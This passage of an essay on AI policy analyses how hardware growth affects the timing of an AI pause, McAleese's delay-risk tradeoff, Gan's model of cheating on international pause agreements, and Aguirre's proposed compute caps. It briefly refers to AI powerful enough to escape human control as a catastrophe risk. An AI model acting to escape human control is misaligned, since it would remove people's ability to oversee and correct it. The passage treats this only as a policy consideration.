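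For the question of timing, the model's most important omission is computation. In the model, the launch risk depends on how much safety research people have done, but not on the stock of hardware. Suppose instead that launching with 2.5 times as much hardware were 2.5 times as dangerous, and that the world's hardware grew 2.5-fold a year. Safety research would then have to remove 60% of the risk every year to keep it level. Even the 50% yearly reduction in the table, which Bostrom describes as brisk, would be too slow to justify waiting.

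### Hardware that piles up during a delay

Bostrom mentions hardware in a list of ways that a pause in AI development could go wrong. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, people will have a large unused capacity when it ends. AI could then advance explosively, before the world had a chance to get used to weaker systems. In an extreme case, people could eventually run dangerous AI on ordinary consumer hardware, and no government could control it.

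Researchers often call this unused capacity a hardware overhang. Stephen McAleese raised concerns about it in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), which examines how delaying superintelligence would affect existential risk from all causes. A delay gives people more time to learn how to control AI, but it also leaves them exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, that a safe superintelligence could help prevent. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI accounts for a large part of it, and to raise the total otherwise. A hardware overhang counts against delay because it could make AI itself more dangerous.

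Suppose the risk from AI is 10% and the risk from everything else is 0.1% a year until superintelligence arrives. A ten-year delay then lowers the total risk if it brings the AI risk below about 9.1%, which is a small reduction to expect from ten years of safety research. But if the extra hardware built during the delay doubled the AI risk to 20%, the research would have to cut that risk by more than half to get it below 9.1%.

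Hardware growth can also undermine an agreement to pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* by Gan considers two countries that stop improving their AI when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly broke the agreement at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it broke the agreement after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.74, because both countries would have many more computers by then.

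The follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month gap because most of its progress comes from copying the leader's ideas, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. In a simplified version of the model, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u) / d,

where d is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month and u is how fast the follower is copying at the start compared with how fast it advances through its own research. A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time imply that u is about 3.9 and d about 0.13.

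In the example, computing capacity grows 16-fold during a two-year pause, but because of diminishing returns, the follower's own research becomes only four times as fast. That reduces u to about 0.98 and the catch-up time to about 5.1 months, close to the 5.74 months in the full model. The catch-up time falls by only about half because copying does not speed up.

The leader has to discover a breach and restart its own program before the follower catches up. As the catch-up time gets shorter, the countries need to pay for more intensive monitoring to discourage cheating. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them after 18.9 months. This happens after 10.9 months if restarting takes two months, and after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If the follower had as many computers as the leader, the catch-up time would be 4.4 months from the start,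 and the agreement would never be worth its cost at the original price of monitoring.

The dates depend on invented values for what each country gains from cooperating and from cheating, so they are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that being overtaken for a while is a serious loss in itself. In the example, a leader that didn't respond to the cheating for all three years of the planned pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The more general conclusion, that cheating gets faster as long as hardware keeps growing, needs fewer assumptions. A pause that is easy to enforce in its first year may therefore be much harder to enforce in its third. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause of five years.

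In this model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% if they keep such an agreement and pause together for a year, and 7% if they pause for two. These figures are based on the assumption that all danger ends when one country completes its takeoff period safely. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until that country completes its own takeoff period, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year pause is 79%.

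A country that slows down alone can make the world less safe. Gan considers a limit on monthly risk that reduces the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%. When the follower keeps racing, the same limit raises the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world from 80% to 97%. The leader slows down most when its AI is already very capable, which gives the follower time to develop equally dangerous AI with less safety research.

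### Capping computation directly

If growing hardware weakens a pause, governments could limit computation as well. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed that no AI model should use more than 10^27 FLOP in training or run at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers could still build specialised tools below those limits, but not superhuman general-purpose AI.

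Such a cap treats computation as a sign of what a single system can do, and doesn't limit the world's total computation. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips could together do roughly 10^23 operations a second, enough to run about a thousand systems at the maximum speed. As chipmakers produced more chips, people could run more of these systems without breaking any rule. Someone who thinks every operation adds the same risk should therefore find the proposal inadequate and prefer a limit on the total number of chips. A limit on each system makes more sense to someone who thinks the danger begins when a system becomes powerful enough to escape human control.

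In Gan's model, extra computers add no hazard by themselves, but they allow a country that breaks the agreement to reach dangerous capability sooner. A limit on each AI model would help only if the cheating country obeyed it. Stopping hardware growth would help more, because the time the follower needs to catch up would stop shrinking during the pause. Inspectors would also find it easier to look for new data centres than to check how existing ones are used.

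Better algorithms would gradually weaken either kind of limit. If they reduced the computation needed for a given capability 2.7-fold a year, a training run of 10^27 FLOP five years from now would match one of about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability constant. A cap on physical computation could therefore give safety researchers more time, but a permanent limit on capability would also require some control over algorithms or regular tests of what AI systems can do.
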